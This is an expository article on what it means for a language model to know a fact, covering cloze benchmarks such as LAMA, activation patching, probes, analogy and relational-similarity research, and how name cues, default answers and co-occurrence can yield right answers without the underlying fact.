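# What it means for a language model to know a fact: recognising a relation and recalling a fact by name

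## Facts, names and relations in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. It also learns many facts this way, and people now use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to look them up. A model may *know* a fact in some ways but not others. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo" may fail when the country goes by another name or the question is in another language. A model that cannot produce a fact may still recognise it. Distinguishing these abilities requires some terms for facts and names, and for how a model turns a question into an answer.

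### From text to prediction

Before a model processes a text, a separate program cuts the text into tokens: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. A common name such as "Japan" may be one token, while a rarer one such as "Ouagadougou" may break into several. Given the tokens so far, a model of the usual kind assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text of $N$ tokens is then the product

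$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, to give more probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. Text like "the capital of Japan is" tends to continue with "Tokyo", so weights that favour "Tokyo" there improve the model's predictions. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them one by one.

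Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of network built as a stack of layers. Each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer revises that vector by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

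where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, one vector per token, and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector halfway through the layer, after the attention step. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "is" can come to carry something about "Japan". The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately and often does the retrieving of facts. After the last layer the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

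Parametric knowledge is the information held in a model's trained weights, as opposed to text supplied in the prompt. If the prompt includes the fact that Tokyo is Japan's capital, the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that recall and copying also differ inside the network. When they switched off some of the feed-forward parts in the middle and upper layers of several models, performance fell sharply on recall from the weights but comparatively little when the answer was in the prompt.

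Researchers mostly test recall with two kinds of prompt. A fill-in-the-blank prompt, or cloze, is a sentence with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Japan is ___". A prompt made of examples puts one or more solved cases before the unsolved one. Merullo and colleagues, for example, gave the question about the capital of France with its answer, Paris, followed by the same question about Poland without an answer. An experimenter can also leave out the word "capital" and write only "France–Paris, Egypt–Cairo, Japan–", so that the relation has to be inferred from the pairs.

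### Triples, entities and surface forms

A fact triple is a fact written as subject, relation, object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Japan, capital, Tokyo). *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) lists these two country-capital pairs as examples of one relationship. Some researchers write the triple the other way round, as (Paris, IsCapitalOf, France). The fact is the same, but if a model has to fill in the object, the answer is now France instead of Paris, and a model that can give one answer may not be able to give the other.

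The members of a triple are entities, the actual country and city. An entity is distinct from its surface forms, the strings that name it in a particular language and script. "Japan", "Nippon", "Japon" and "日本" are four surface forms of one country. Relations have surface forms too, such as "capital", "capital city" and "capitale". A single string can also name several entities, as "Paris" names a city in France and another in Texas.

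A database can give Japan an identifier and store all the country's names under it. A language model starts with no such identifiers. It takes in and produces strings, and "Japan" and "日本" enter it as different tokens with different starting vectors. If the model treats them as names for the same country, training must have produced weights that bring their representations together somewhere in the layers.

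### Four abilities

With the capitals of France and Japan as the example, "knowing the fact" can mean any of these:

1. Relational recognition: grasping which relation France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo share, whether or not anyone names it.
2. Verification: telling that Japan–Tokyo stands in the capital relation and Japan–Osaka does not.
3. Recall by name: producing "Tokyo" when a prompt names the entity and the relation, as in "The capital of Japan is".
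4. Recall under another name: producing the same city for "Nippon", or for "La capitale du Japon est".

Someone can recognise a relation without being able to verify a particular instance of it. They may understand what a capital is, and see that Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan, without knowing whether Burkina Faso's capital is Ouagadougou or Bobo-Dioulasso. After seeing the right answer often enough, they may reliably pick it out from the options but still be unable to recall it without them.

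Language models, too, can recognise some facts that they cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained models from four open families on paraphrases of them. In every family, at both sizes tested (roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters), the ability to judge a proposed answer developed before the ability to produce it. They also tested larger models on real facts. For basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are easier because random guessing gets half of them right, but a model that always said yes would not have rejected any false scores. The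 difficulty also depends on the false answer. "The capital of France is Banana" takes less knowledge to reject than "The capital of France is London".

Someone can likewise recall a fact under one name but not under another. A traveller who knows Japan's capital but has never heard the word "Nippon" cannot say what Nippon's capital is. Rewording the relation can also make recall fail. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to "The capital of Germany is" and "Hamburg" to "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

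The four are not ordered so that each requires the ones before it. A model might produce "Tokyo" only because the word often appears near "Japan", without using the capital relation. A model can also produce the right answer but fail to reject a wrong one. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed version of an invented fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct alongside it. The models' training text had never stated that the old answer was now false.

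### The definition of 2019

Much of the research on facts in language models goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). They define a model as knowing a fact (subject, relation, object) if it can correctly fill in the missing object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. Their example was "Dante was born in ___", with Florence as the answer.

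They built a test on this definition, called LAMA. Its main part covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of triples, with at most 1,000 facts for each. The researchers wrote one English template by hand for each relation, and each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. BERT-large performed best. It is a Google model with 340 million parameters that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Averaged over the relations, it ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts. A baseline that always guessed the most common object for the relation scored 22.0%, so the overall margin was not large. For relations that pair one thing with exactly one other, such as "capital of", BERT-large reached 74.5%.

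LAMA tests a narrow form of recall by name. The blank always stands for the object, which must be a single token, so capitals whose names split into several tokens are excluded. The score doesn't cover verification, relational recognition or recall in another language. The researchers tested changes of wording only in a side analysis, where they hid the object in ten different Wikipedia sentences per fact. BERT's rankings varied relatively little across these sentences, but it had been trained on Wikipedia and may have already seen them.

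Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that they used a single template for each relation. Other wordings did better or worse for some relations, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-For" and returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for". The comparison is a fair defence of the test, but it assumes that the user is responsible for finding the right wording. Fierro and colleagues point out that under this definition a model knows a fact if it answers correctly for just one wording, and later definitions require more, such as right answers across paraphrases.

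BERT-large generally supplied an object of the right type even when the object was wrong. Asked for Joe Cocker's record label, it ranked EMI first and the listed answer, Capitol, fourth. It seems to have recognised the relation without recalling the fact, although the template contained the words "music label", which alone narrow the possible answers. Petroni and colleagues warned that, even where the model answered correctly, it might have learned only which objects tend to occur with which subjects.

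### Activation patching

A model's answers often don't show which of these abilities it has used, so researchers also intervene on its hidden states. In activation patching, they copy an internal vector from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the model's internal vectors from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one vector with its saved counterpart during the run. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied vector carried information about the landmark that the model uses. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where that information affects the prediction.

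In symbols, following Barez and colleagues, the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ stands for the copied-in values and $M$ is some score of the output, for instance how far the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris".

The two prompts determine what a patching experiment can find. If they differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds where the model processes the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt to find where the model processes the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find the part that selects which attribute to recall. Researchers can therefore test entity, language and relation separately. But patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss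 whatever makes the answer a country, since both runs share it.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. If two components can each produce the answer alone, restoring either one brings it back, but breaking only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who ran only the second test would wrongly dismiss both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also warns that a transplanted state could put the model in a condition it would never reach in ordinary use.

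Merullo and colleagues used a form of patching on GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They took the vector that a feed-forward part adds when the model goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and inserted it while the model processed a meaningless string of words that contained "China" but no hint of capitals. "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries tested, the right capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% the insertion had no real effect. Occasionally the model predicted another city, such as Vienna for Armenia. They suspect that the model had only a weak link between the less often mentioned countries and their capitals, which would explain how it could apply the relation to Armenia without recalling the right city.

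### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from hidden states. To test whether a model's hidden states contain a country's continent, one would collect the states for many country names, label each with its continent, train the classifier on some of the countries and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes $\hat y = g(Wh+b)$ from the hidden state $h$, where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy means the information is present in a form the probe can extract.

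A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, because later layers may never draw on it. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property or, if it is complex enough, computed the answer itself from other information. To guard against an over-powerful probe, researchers can use a control task, training the same kind of probe on random labels and comparing its performance with that on the real ones. This does not show whether the model depends on what the probe found. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state, either by patching it or by removing the direction that the probe reads, and observe the model's behaviour. If the behaviour does not change, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

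Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order, a task for which the right computation is known. In the harder versions of the task, a probe recovered the nesting depth fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the direction it used did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that depth plays some part in steering that attention, so we can safely conclude only that the model could do without the direction the probe had found.

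The same gap appears in a larger model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, and split it into many small features. Switching off the features that both the probe and the model's own behaviour relied on flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A model can even give a wrong answer when the correct information is present inside it. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials in which the model had just answered wrongly.

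## Relational similarity

France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo are alike because in each pair the city is the capital of the country. This is relational similarity, a likeness between the relations in two pairs. Attributional similarity is a likeness between two things based on shared properties, such as those of dogs and wolves. A dog has little in common with a bark, but dog–bark resembles cat–meow because each pairs an animal with its sound. In *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006), Turney treats the two kinds of similarity as different functions: $\mathrm{sim}_a(A,B)$ compares two words, while $\mathrm{sim}_r(A{:}B,\,C{:}D)$ compares two pairs. Two pairs with high relational similarity form an analogy, written A:B::C:D and read "A is to B as C is to D".

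In a near analogy, the corresponding members also resemble each other. Turney's example is mason:stone::carpenter:wood, where both workers are craftsmen and both materials are for building. His example of a far analogy is traffic:street::water:riverbed, where traffic does not resemble water. France:Paris::Japan:Tokyo is a near analogy, which makes it a weak test. A model could match the pairs just because each contains a country and a city, and it would then match France–Paris with Japan–Osaka too.

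### Structure mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the best-known theory of how people understand analogies. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) defines an attribute as a predicate with one argument, such as LARGE(x), and a relation as a predicate with two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y). To understand "The hydrogen atom is like our solar system", a listener matches the nucleus to the sun and the electron to a planet, then applies the solar system's relations to the atom but ignores the attributes. The listener infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Overall resemblance between the matched objects matters little. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

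Some relations don't carry over in the analogy between the solar system and the atom. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but only "more massive" applies to the nucleus and its electrons. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, under which people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and revolution form such a system, because changing one changes others, while temperature is not part of it.

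Systematicity helps less with word pairs, which usually come without a system of connected relations. Paris is both France's capital and its largest city, and the pair "France–Paris" doesn't show which relation is meant. The theory also assumes that a person already knows about the sun and the planets. It explains how people use that knowledge in an analogy, but not how they acquired it.

People weigh relations and attributes differently when judging similarity than when judging difference. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1990), in *Similarity involving attributes and relations*, gave people a standard and two options, one that shared its relations and one that shared its attributes. People tended to pick the relational option as more similar to the standard, and also as more different from it. Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetry in similarity and difference judgments results from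 asymmetry in the complexity*, found the same pattern with 184 students, using word pairs and geometric shapes. For the standard thorn:rose, for example, finger:hand shares the part–whole relation, while shrub:bush shares the topic of garden plants. In trials that set relations against attributes, students picked the relational option as more similar 61% of the time and as more different 62% of the time.

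Ichien and colleagues suggest that people understand "different" as "not the same", and that this extra step leaves less capacity for comparing relations. In support, students who judged difference did worse than those who judged similarity on trials with a clear relational answer (69% against 81%), but equally well on trials that could be answered from attributes. Whatever the explanation, people judge similarity by both attributes and relations, and the wording of the question affects how much each counts.

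### Matching complete pairs

Turney's method measures relational similarity from the phrases in which two words occur together. For a pair such as quart:volume, it works roughly as follows:

1. Make alternative pairs from a thesaurus, such as gallon:volume, and keep the three that occur together most often.
2. Search about 50 billion words of English for phrases of up to five words that have one of the two words at each end, such as "volume in quarts".
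3. Turn the phrases into patterns by replacing some of the words in between with wild cards, and keep the 4,000 most common patterns.
4. Count how often each pair occurs with each pattern. This gives a row of numbers for each pair, which a standard matrix technique then smooths.
5. Compare two pairs by the cosine of the angle between their rows, $\cos(r_1,r_2)=\frac{r_1\cdot r_2}{\|r_1\|\,\|r_2\|}$, and average in the alternatives that score at least as high as the originals.

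Turney tested his method on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each question gave a pair of words, such as mason:stone, and five other pairs to choose from. The method got 56% right, against about 57% for the average college-bound student, 47% for an earlier method and 20% for guessing. He also scored the options by attributional similarity alone, comparing mason with carpenter and stone with wood. The best measure of this kind got 35% right, so comparing the words helps, but much less than comparing the relations.

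Later systems used language models. *RelBERT* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2023) trained a small language model to give each word pair a single vector, so that pairs with similar relations have similar vectors. The model scored 73% on the SAT questions, 20 percentage points more than the much larger GPT-3 scored when given no examples. The training pairs had ordinary lexical relations, such as opposites or part and whole, but the model also did well on relations between named entities.

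But Ushio and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which language models accepted both Paris:France and Rome:France as examples of "capital of". The models' answers seem to have depended on whether each pair consisted of a city and a country, not on whether the city was that country's capital.

### The parallelogram rule

Other analogy tests leave out the last word, so the model has to complete A:B::C:? instead of choosing between complete pairs. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) traces a geometric account of this task to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson in 1973. On their account, concepts are points in a mental space and a relation is the step from one point to another. The step that leads from A to B should also lead from C to the missing word, D, so the four points form a parallelogram.

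The idea became famous with word embeddings, vectors that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it. The standard example is king − man + woman ≈ queen. With invented vectors of two numbers each, let man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 2), king = (5, 1) and queen = (5, 2). Then

$$\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}=(5,1)-(1,1)+(1,2)=(5,2)=\text{queen}.$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers and the sum almost never lands exactly on a word. The usual method therefore picks the word $x$ whose vector has the highest cosine with the sum, and excludes the three words in the question:

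$$x^*=\operatorname*{argmax}_{x\notin\{\text{man},\,\text{woman},\,\text{king}\}}\cos(x,\ \text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}).$$

The exclusion can change the answer. Suppose queen is at (4, 3) instead. The step from king to queen is now (−1, 2), which no longer matches the step from man to woman, (0, 1). The sum is still (5, 2), and its cosine is 0.98 with king and 0.97 with queen, so the answer would be "king" if king were allowed. Excluding king makes the answer "queen", even if we add an unrelated word such as bread at (1, 5). We needed man and woman only to exclude them, because queen is the closest to king of the words allowed.

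Linzen (2016) showed that this happens with real vectors in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. When he removed the exclusion, the nearest word was the starting word (here "king") in 93% of cases. For plurals, picking the starting word's nearest neighbour, without using the example pair, gave the right answer 70% of the time. Even moving in the opposite direction gave the right answer 45% of the time.

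Linzen also reversed the questions. If a relation is a consistent step between vectors, the method should work about as well backwards. For well-known capitals, accuracy was 90% from capital to country but only 53% from country to capital. Linzen acknowledges that a person would also avoid repeating the words in the question, but he argues that a rule added by hand can't be evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

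*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used a harder set of 98,000 questions on 40 relations. Accuracy fell as the distance between the starting word and the answer grew. Some questions are also impossible because the method excludes the words in the question from its possible answers. For example, the answer to "Peru is to Spanish as Mexico is to ?" is "Spanish", which is already in the question.

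Word vectors may still contain relations despite these objections. In Linzen's main test, the parallelogram rule beat his simpler baselines in every category and averaged 60%, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour alone. Rogers and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a trained classifier recovered relations that the rule had missed. A score on the parallelogram test, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether a consistent relation is present.

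### People and language models on the same analogies

Liu and colleagues gave 846 unfinished analogies to six language models from 2025, two from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini and o4-mini) and four open ones. Each model answered every analogy 40 times, in four wordings. They compared these answers with about 26,000 that people had given in an earlier study. They then had 390 people rate completed analogies from 1 to 7 by how similar the two relations were.

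Raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's answers, and the sixth model's ratings did not differ significantly from people's. The advantage was small, at most 0.18 of a point, and came mostly from the weaker human answers. The most common answers made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse.

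The differences between people and models varied by relation. On opposites, as in happy:sad::black:white, they agreed almost perfectly. On relations between an object and its state, the models often did better. For novice:inexperience::child:?, they answered "immaturity", which raters preferred to the usual human answer, "youth". Some disagreements came from interpreting the relation differently. For diary:person::biography:?, people tended to answer "author" and models "subject". Both answers are reasonable because a diary is both by and about a person. Marking either one wrong would penalise an interpretation of the relation without testing whether the model can use relations.

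The study also gives the parallelogram rule some support. In an older set of word vectors, answers that fitted the parallelogram better tended to get higher ratings, while closeness to the third word did not explain the models' advantage. But when Liu and colleagues used vectors from inside the four open models, the fit predicted the ratings much less well. The parallelogram may describe which analogies people find good without describing how people or models arrive at them.

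### Missing relation or missing fact

One item in that set was everest:mountain::charles:?. When the human answers were collected, people said "prince", but by 2026 the right answer was "king". Someone who still answered "prince" would have understood the relation between an individual and its kind, but their knowledge of Charles would have been out of date.

"France is to Paris as Japan is to ?" has the same weakness. It tests both whether a model can infer the relation from France–Paris and whether it can recall the fact about Japan. If the model answers "Kyoto", we can't tell whether it inferred "capital" and recalled the wrong city or inferred a different relation, such as "city famous for its old buildings". A correct answer is ambiguous too, because "Japan" alone might be enough to produce "Tokyo".

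Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, dealt with both problems by filtering their questions. For "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", they asked each model directly who wrote each book, and kept the analogy only if the model got both right. They also dropped it if the model could answer "George Orwell" from "1984 is to" alone, or from the full prompt with Jane Austen's name left out. Failures on the remaining questions are much better evidence that a model has trouble with the relation, but they aren't conclusive, because the direct question names the relation in familiar words and a model may need those words to recall the fact.

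Lee and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To see what the hidden states contained, they inserted these states into other prompts that led the model to describe them in words. Information about the entities, such as Jane Austen and *1984*, was present in both successful and failed cases, but information about the relation was much scarcer in the failed ones.

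They then tried to repair the failures. Replacing the example pair with another pair in the same relation, from an analogy the model had solved, corrected 32% to 38% of them. For those that remained, they copied the hidden state at the second entity (Jane Austen, in the example) to the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy. This corrected another 26% to 38%. So in some cases the model had failed to extract the relation, and in others it had extracted useful information that did not reach the place where it was needed. People, by contrast, mostly find it easy to apply a relation once they have identified it. The repair figures are somewhat favourable to the method because they cover three relations and report the best combination of layers for the copying.

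Matching complete pairs avoids most of this difficulty because the model doesn't have to produce the missing fact. Suppose it has to match France–Paris with either Japan–Tokyo or Japan–yen. A model that can't recall Tokyo unprompted can still choose correctly, so success depends less on recall and more on recognising the relation. But the model can also reject "yen" just because it isn't a city. Replacing "yen" with "Osaka" removes that shortcut, but then the model has to know which city is the capital, so the test becomes one of verifying a fact. An experimenter could avoid this by using invented countries and stating in the prompt which city is the capital and which is only the largest.

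Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2020), in *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT*, give another reason to judge pairs as wholes. When they put "Macintosh" into a sentence about capitals and left the other slot blank, one of BERT's top predictions was "Apple"; the two words are related, but not as a capital and its country. They therefore trained a classifier on complete sentences, with reversed and mismatched pairs as negative examples, so that it would learn to accept "Rome is the capital of Italy" and reject "Rome is the capital of France".

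### Changing the surface and keeping the structure

Far analogies allow a stricter test, since the right answer shares few words or attributes with the source. Lee and colleagues used 360 questions built from short stories. Each had a source story, an analogous story with different contents, and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns but not its structure. An answer counted only if the model picked the analogous story in both orders of the options.

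Probes on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could tell analogous pairs of stories from pairs that merely shared words, with an average accuracy of 83% in layers 20 to 30. Lee and colleagues also measured how closely the words of two stories corresponded inside the model, by counting pairs of tokens that were each other's nearest match. In one analogy, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", much as the sun matches the nucleus in Gentner's theory. When the model correctly chose the analogous story over the distractor, the source story matched the analogous story better. When it chose wrongly, the distractor usually matched better in most layers. Lee and colleagues did not test whether altering these matches would change the model's answers, so the matching may accompany a correct choice without causing it.

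## Lexical association and right answers without the fact

Lexical association, a learned link between word strings, can lead a model to the right answer without the relation by at least four routes:

1. Verbatim continuation: the training text contained the sentence, and the model continues it from memory.
2. A cue in the name: "Fiat Multipla" contains the name of its maker, and a person with an Italian-sounding name probably speaks Italian.
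3. A default answer: some wordings favour one answer for almost any subject, as "was born in" might favour "London".
4. Co-occurrence: a word appears so often near the subject's name that the model produces it whatever the relation.

All four often lead to the right answer, so a model's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it owes to them.

### Typical category words

Researchers met a similar problem in classifiers that had to decide whether one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "dog". Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that these classifiers often learned about one of the words instead of the relation between them, which is known as lexical memorisation. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of training data that contain dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal as correct pairs. A classifier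 can learn from these that "animal" is a typical category word, and it will then accept any pair that ends in "animal", even table–animal.

To prevent this, Levy and colleagues split the data so that no word occurred in both the training pairs and the test pairs. This discards every pair with one word assigned to training and the other to testing. It also doesn't work for large language models, because their training data already contains nearly every common word. Researchers instead vary the names, the wording or the relation in their questions and check whether the answers change as they should.

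### Cues in names

BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) used such cases in *E-BERT* to argue that BERT often guesses from names. They measured the effect by removing questions with helpful names from the LAMA benchmark.

They first deleted every question whose answer was part of the subject's name, which removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Then, for questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they prompted BERT to predict where each part of the person's name was common. For Jean Marais, for example, they deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions for "Jean" or "Marais". BERT-base scored 29.2% on the original questions and 20.2%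 on those that remained.

Helpful names probably explain much of BERT's drop. A version of BERT that received a vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia, in place of the name scored almost the same before and after the filter (29.1% and 28.2%). If the deleted questions had simply been easier, its score would probably have dropped more. But the filter doesn't show that BERT guessed on any particular deleted question. It might have associated "Jean" with French and also known that Marais spoke it.

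A name cue can lead a model to recall real facts about other people. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses this deliberately, in a system that predicts a person's nationality by having language models recall famous people with the same name. For "Tanaka", these might include the Japanese politician Kakuei Tanaka. The method has limits, because "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, and migration and marriage weaken the link between names and nationalities (*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, 2026).

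Names don't always affect the answer. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested several model families in five languages with questions that identified an entity through context instead of naming it. The models generally did worse on these than on direct questions, but real personal names in the text did not consistently bias their answers. The test used only a small set of common names, and it is quite different from asking for Ceccaldi's native language, where the name is the main clue.

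### Default answers

LAMA also rewards a model for guessing common answers. For the average relation, the five most common answers are correct for 48% of the questions. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a comparable set with the same 41 relations, but made each possible answer to a relation correct equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The five answers it gave most often still made up 52% of its responses, although the five most common correct answers now accounted for less than 8% of the questions.

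Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT's likely answers without a subject correlated strongly (above 0.6) with its answers when the subject was included. They concluded that BERT mostly makes guided guesses, where the wording sets the likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence. That conclusion may be a little too strong, since the new questions put more weight on rare answers, which are probably harder to recall.

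Their results also bear on the search for better prompts. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by finding better wordings automatically. They argued, as Petroni and colleagues had, that a poor prompt can hide facts the model knows. But for where someone worked, one of the wordings from this search was "x was born in y", which scored 40%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11%. The higher-scoring prompt describes the wrong relation, and seems to do well because its default answers happen to match the most common right ones.

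Solved examples in the prompt can mislead in a similar way. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) reports raising BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA's main part from 32.5% to 44.8% with ten examples per question. One of the biggest gains was on religion, where "Islamic" fits the template "is affiliated with the ___ religion" but the expected answer was "Islam". The examples showed BERT which form to use. Cao and colleagues found that examples mainly help BERT give an answer of the right type, such as a city, and don't reliably help it choose the right city.

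Giving BERT-large ten examples lowered its accuracy on birthplaces from 16.1% to 11.5%. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had been guessing birthplaces from people's names and that the examples interfered with this guessing.

Default answers help much less with capitals. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) identified the LAMA facts that a model could get right without any knowledge from BERT's original training. The models tested included a simple word-based classifier and a BERT with all its weights reset, each trained on examples of the relation. At least one of them got the answer right for 254 of 473 facts about religion, but for only 3 of 935 facts about capitals. Many people share a religion, while each country has its own capital.

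### Words that occur together

But co-occurrence can produce wrong answers about capitals. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) cites earlier findings that models sometimes name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears near "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does.

To study this under controlled conditions, researchers trained Llama 3 and Gemma, open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on invented facts. Two examples are that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. Some models were trained on ten plain wordings of each fact, and others on passages that only implied it. In a version with real names, the passage states that London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green. Here "Paris" appears near "France" no more often than "London" does.

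Zhang and colleagues then compared two ratios, shown here with the real capital of France:

$$\text{comparison}=\frac{p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{The capital city of France is})}{p(\text{London}\mid\text{The capital city of France is})}$$

$$\text{negation}=\frac{p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{The capital city of France is})}{p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{The capital city of France is not})}$$

A model that has only linked the words should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, because it favours "Paris" whether or not the sentence contains "not". The models trained on plain statements showed this pattern, while those trained on the indirect passages scored well on both ratios.

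Both groups answered simple questions almost perfectly, but they differed on questions that used the facts in other ways. A typical two-step question asked which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. Llama 3 8B got 39% of the two-step questions right after plain statements and 93% after indirect passages. When the question gave the animal and asked for the city, the scores were 53% and 98%.

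Language models often handle "not" badly, but this is less likely to explain the negation ratio here, because the same models responded to "not" after the indirect training. They also learned something beyond word links from the plain statements, since Llama 3 8B got 58% of multiple-choice questions right. The training set had only 20 pairs of facts. A well-known capital appears in many more contexts during a model's original training, so the model may well have learned Tokyo in a more usable form than Copperton.

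### Answers that change with the wording

If a model is continuing a memorised sentence, rewording the question should make it fail. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies this idea to 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Each question has a paraphrased version and a version that describes the key entities instead of naming them. A drop in accuracy on the paraphrases suggests that a model relied on familiar wording. A drop on the descriptions is harder to interpret, because the model also has to work out what they refer to.

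Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested paraphrases on a larger scale in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). Their set, ParaRel, contains 328 wordings of 38 relations, such as "originally aired on" and "premiered on" for television series. For a fact with $n$ wordings, they compared the model's answers for all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and measured consistency as the share of pairs that agreed. If three of four wordings give "Showtime" and the fourth gives "NBC", three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%.

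BERT-large gave the same answer to two paraphrases of a query only 61% of the time, even though the test allowed only answers that were possible for the relation. It got 48% of the facts right with LAMA's original wordings, but only 29.5% right under every wording. A baseline that always gave the relation's most common answer was perfectly consistent and got 23% of the facts right. So a model can pass a paraphrase test without knowing anything about the subject.

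Newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Although these averages are close, for 30% of the questions its answers fell into more than one category (right, wrong or not attempted) across the wordings.

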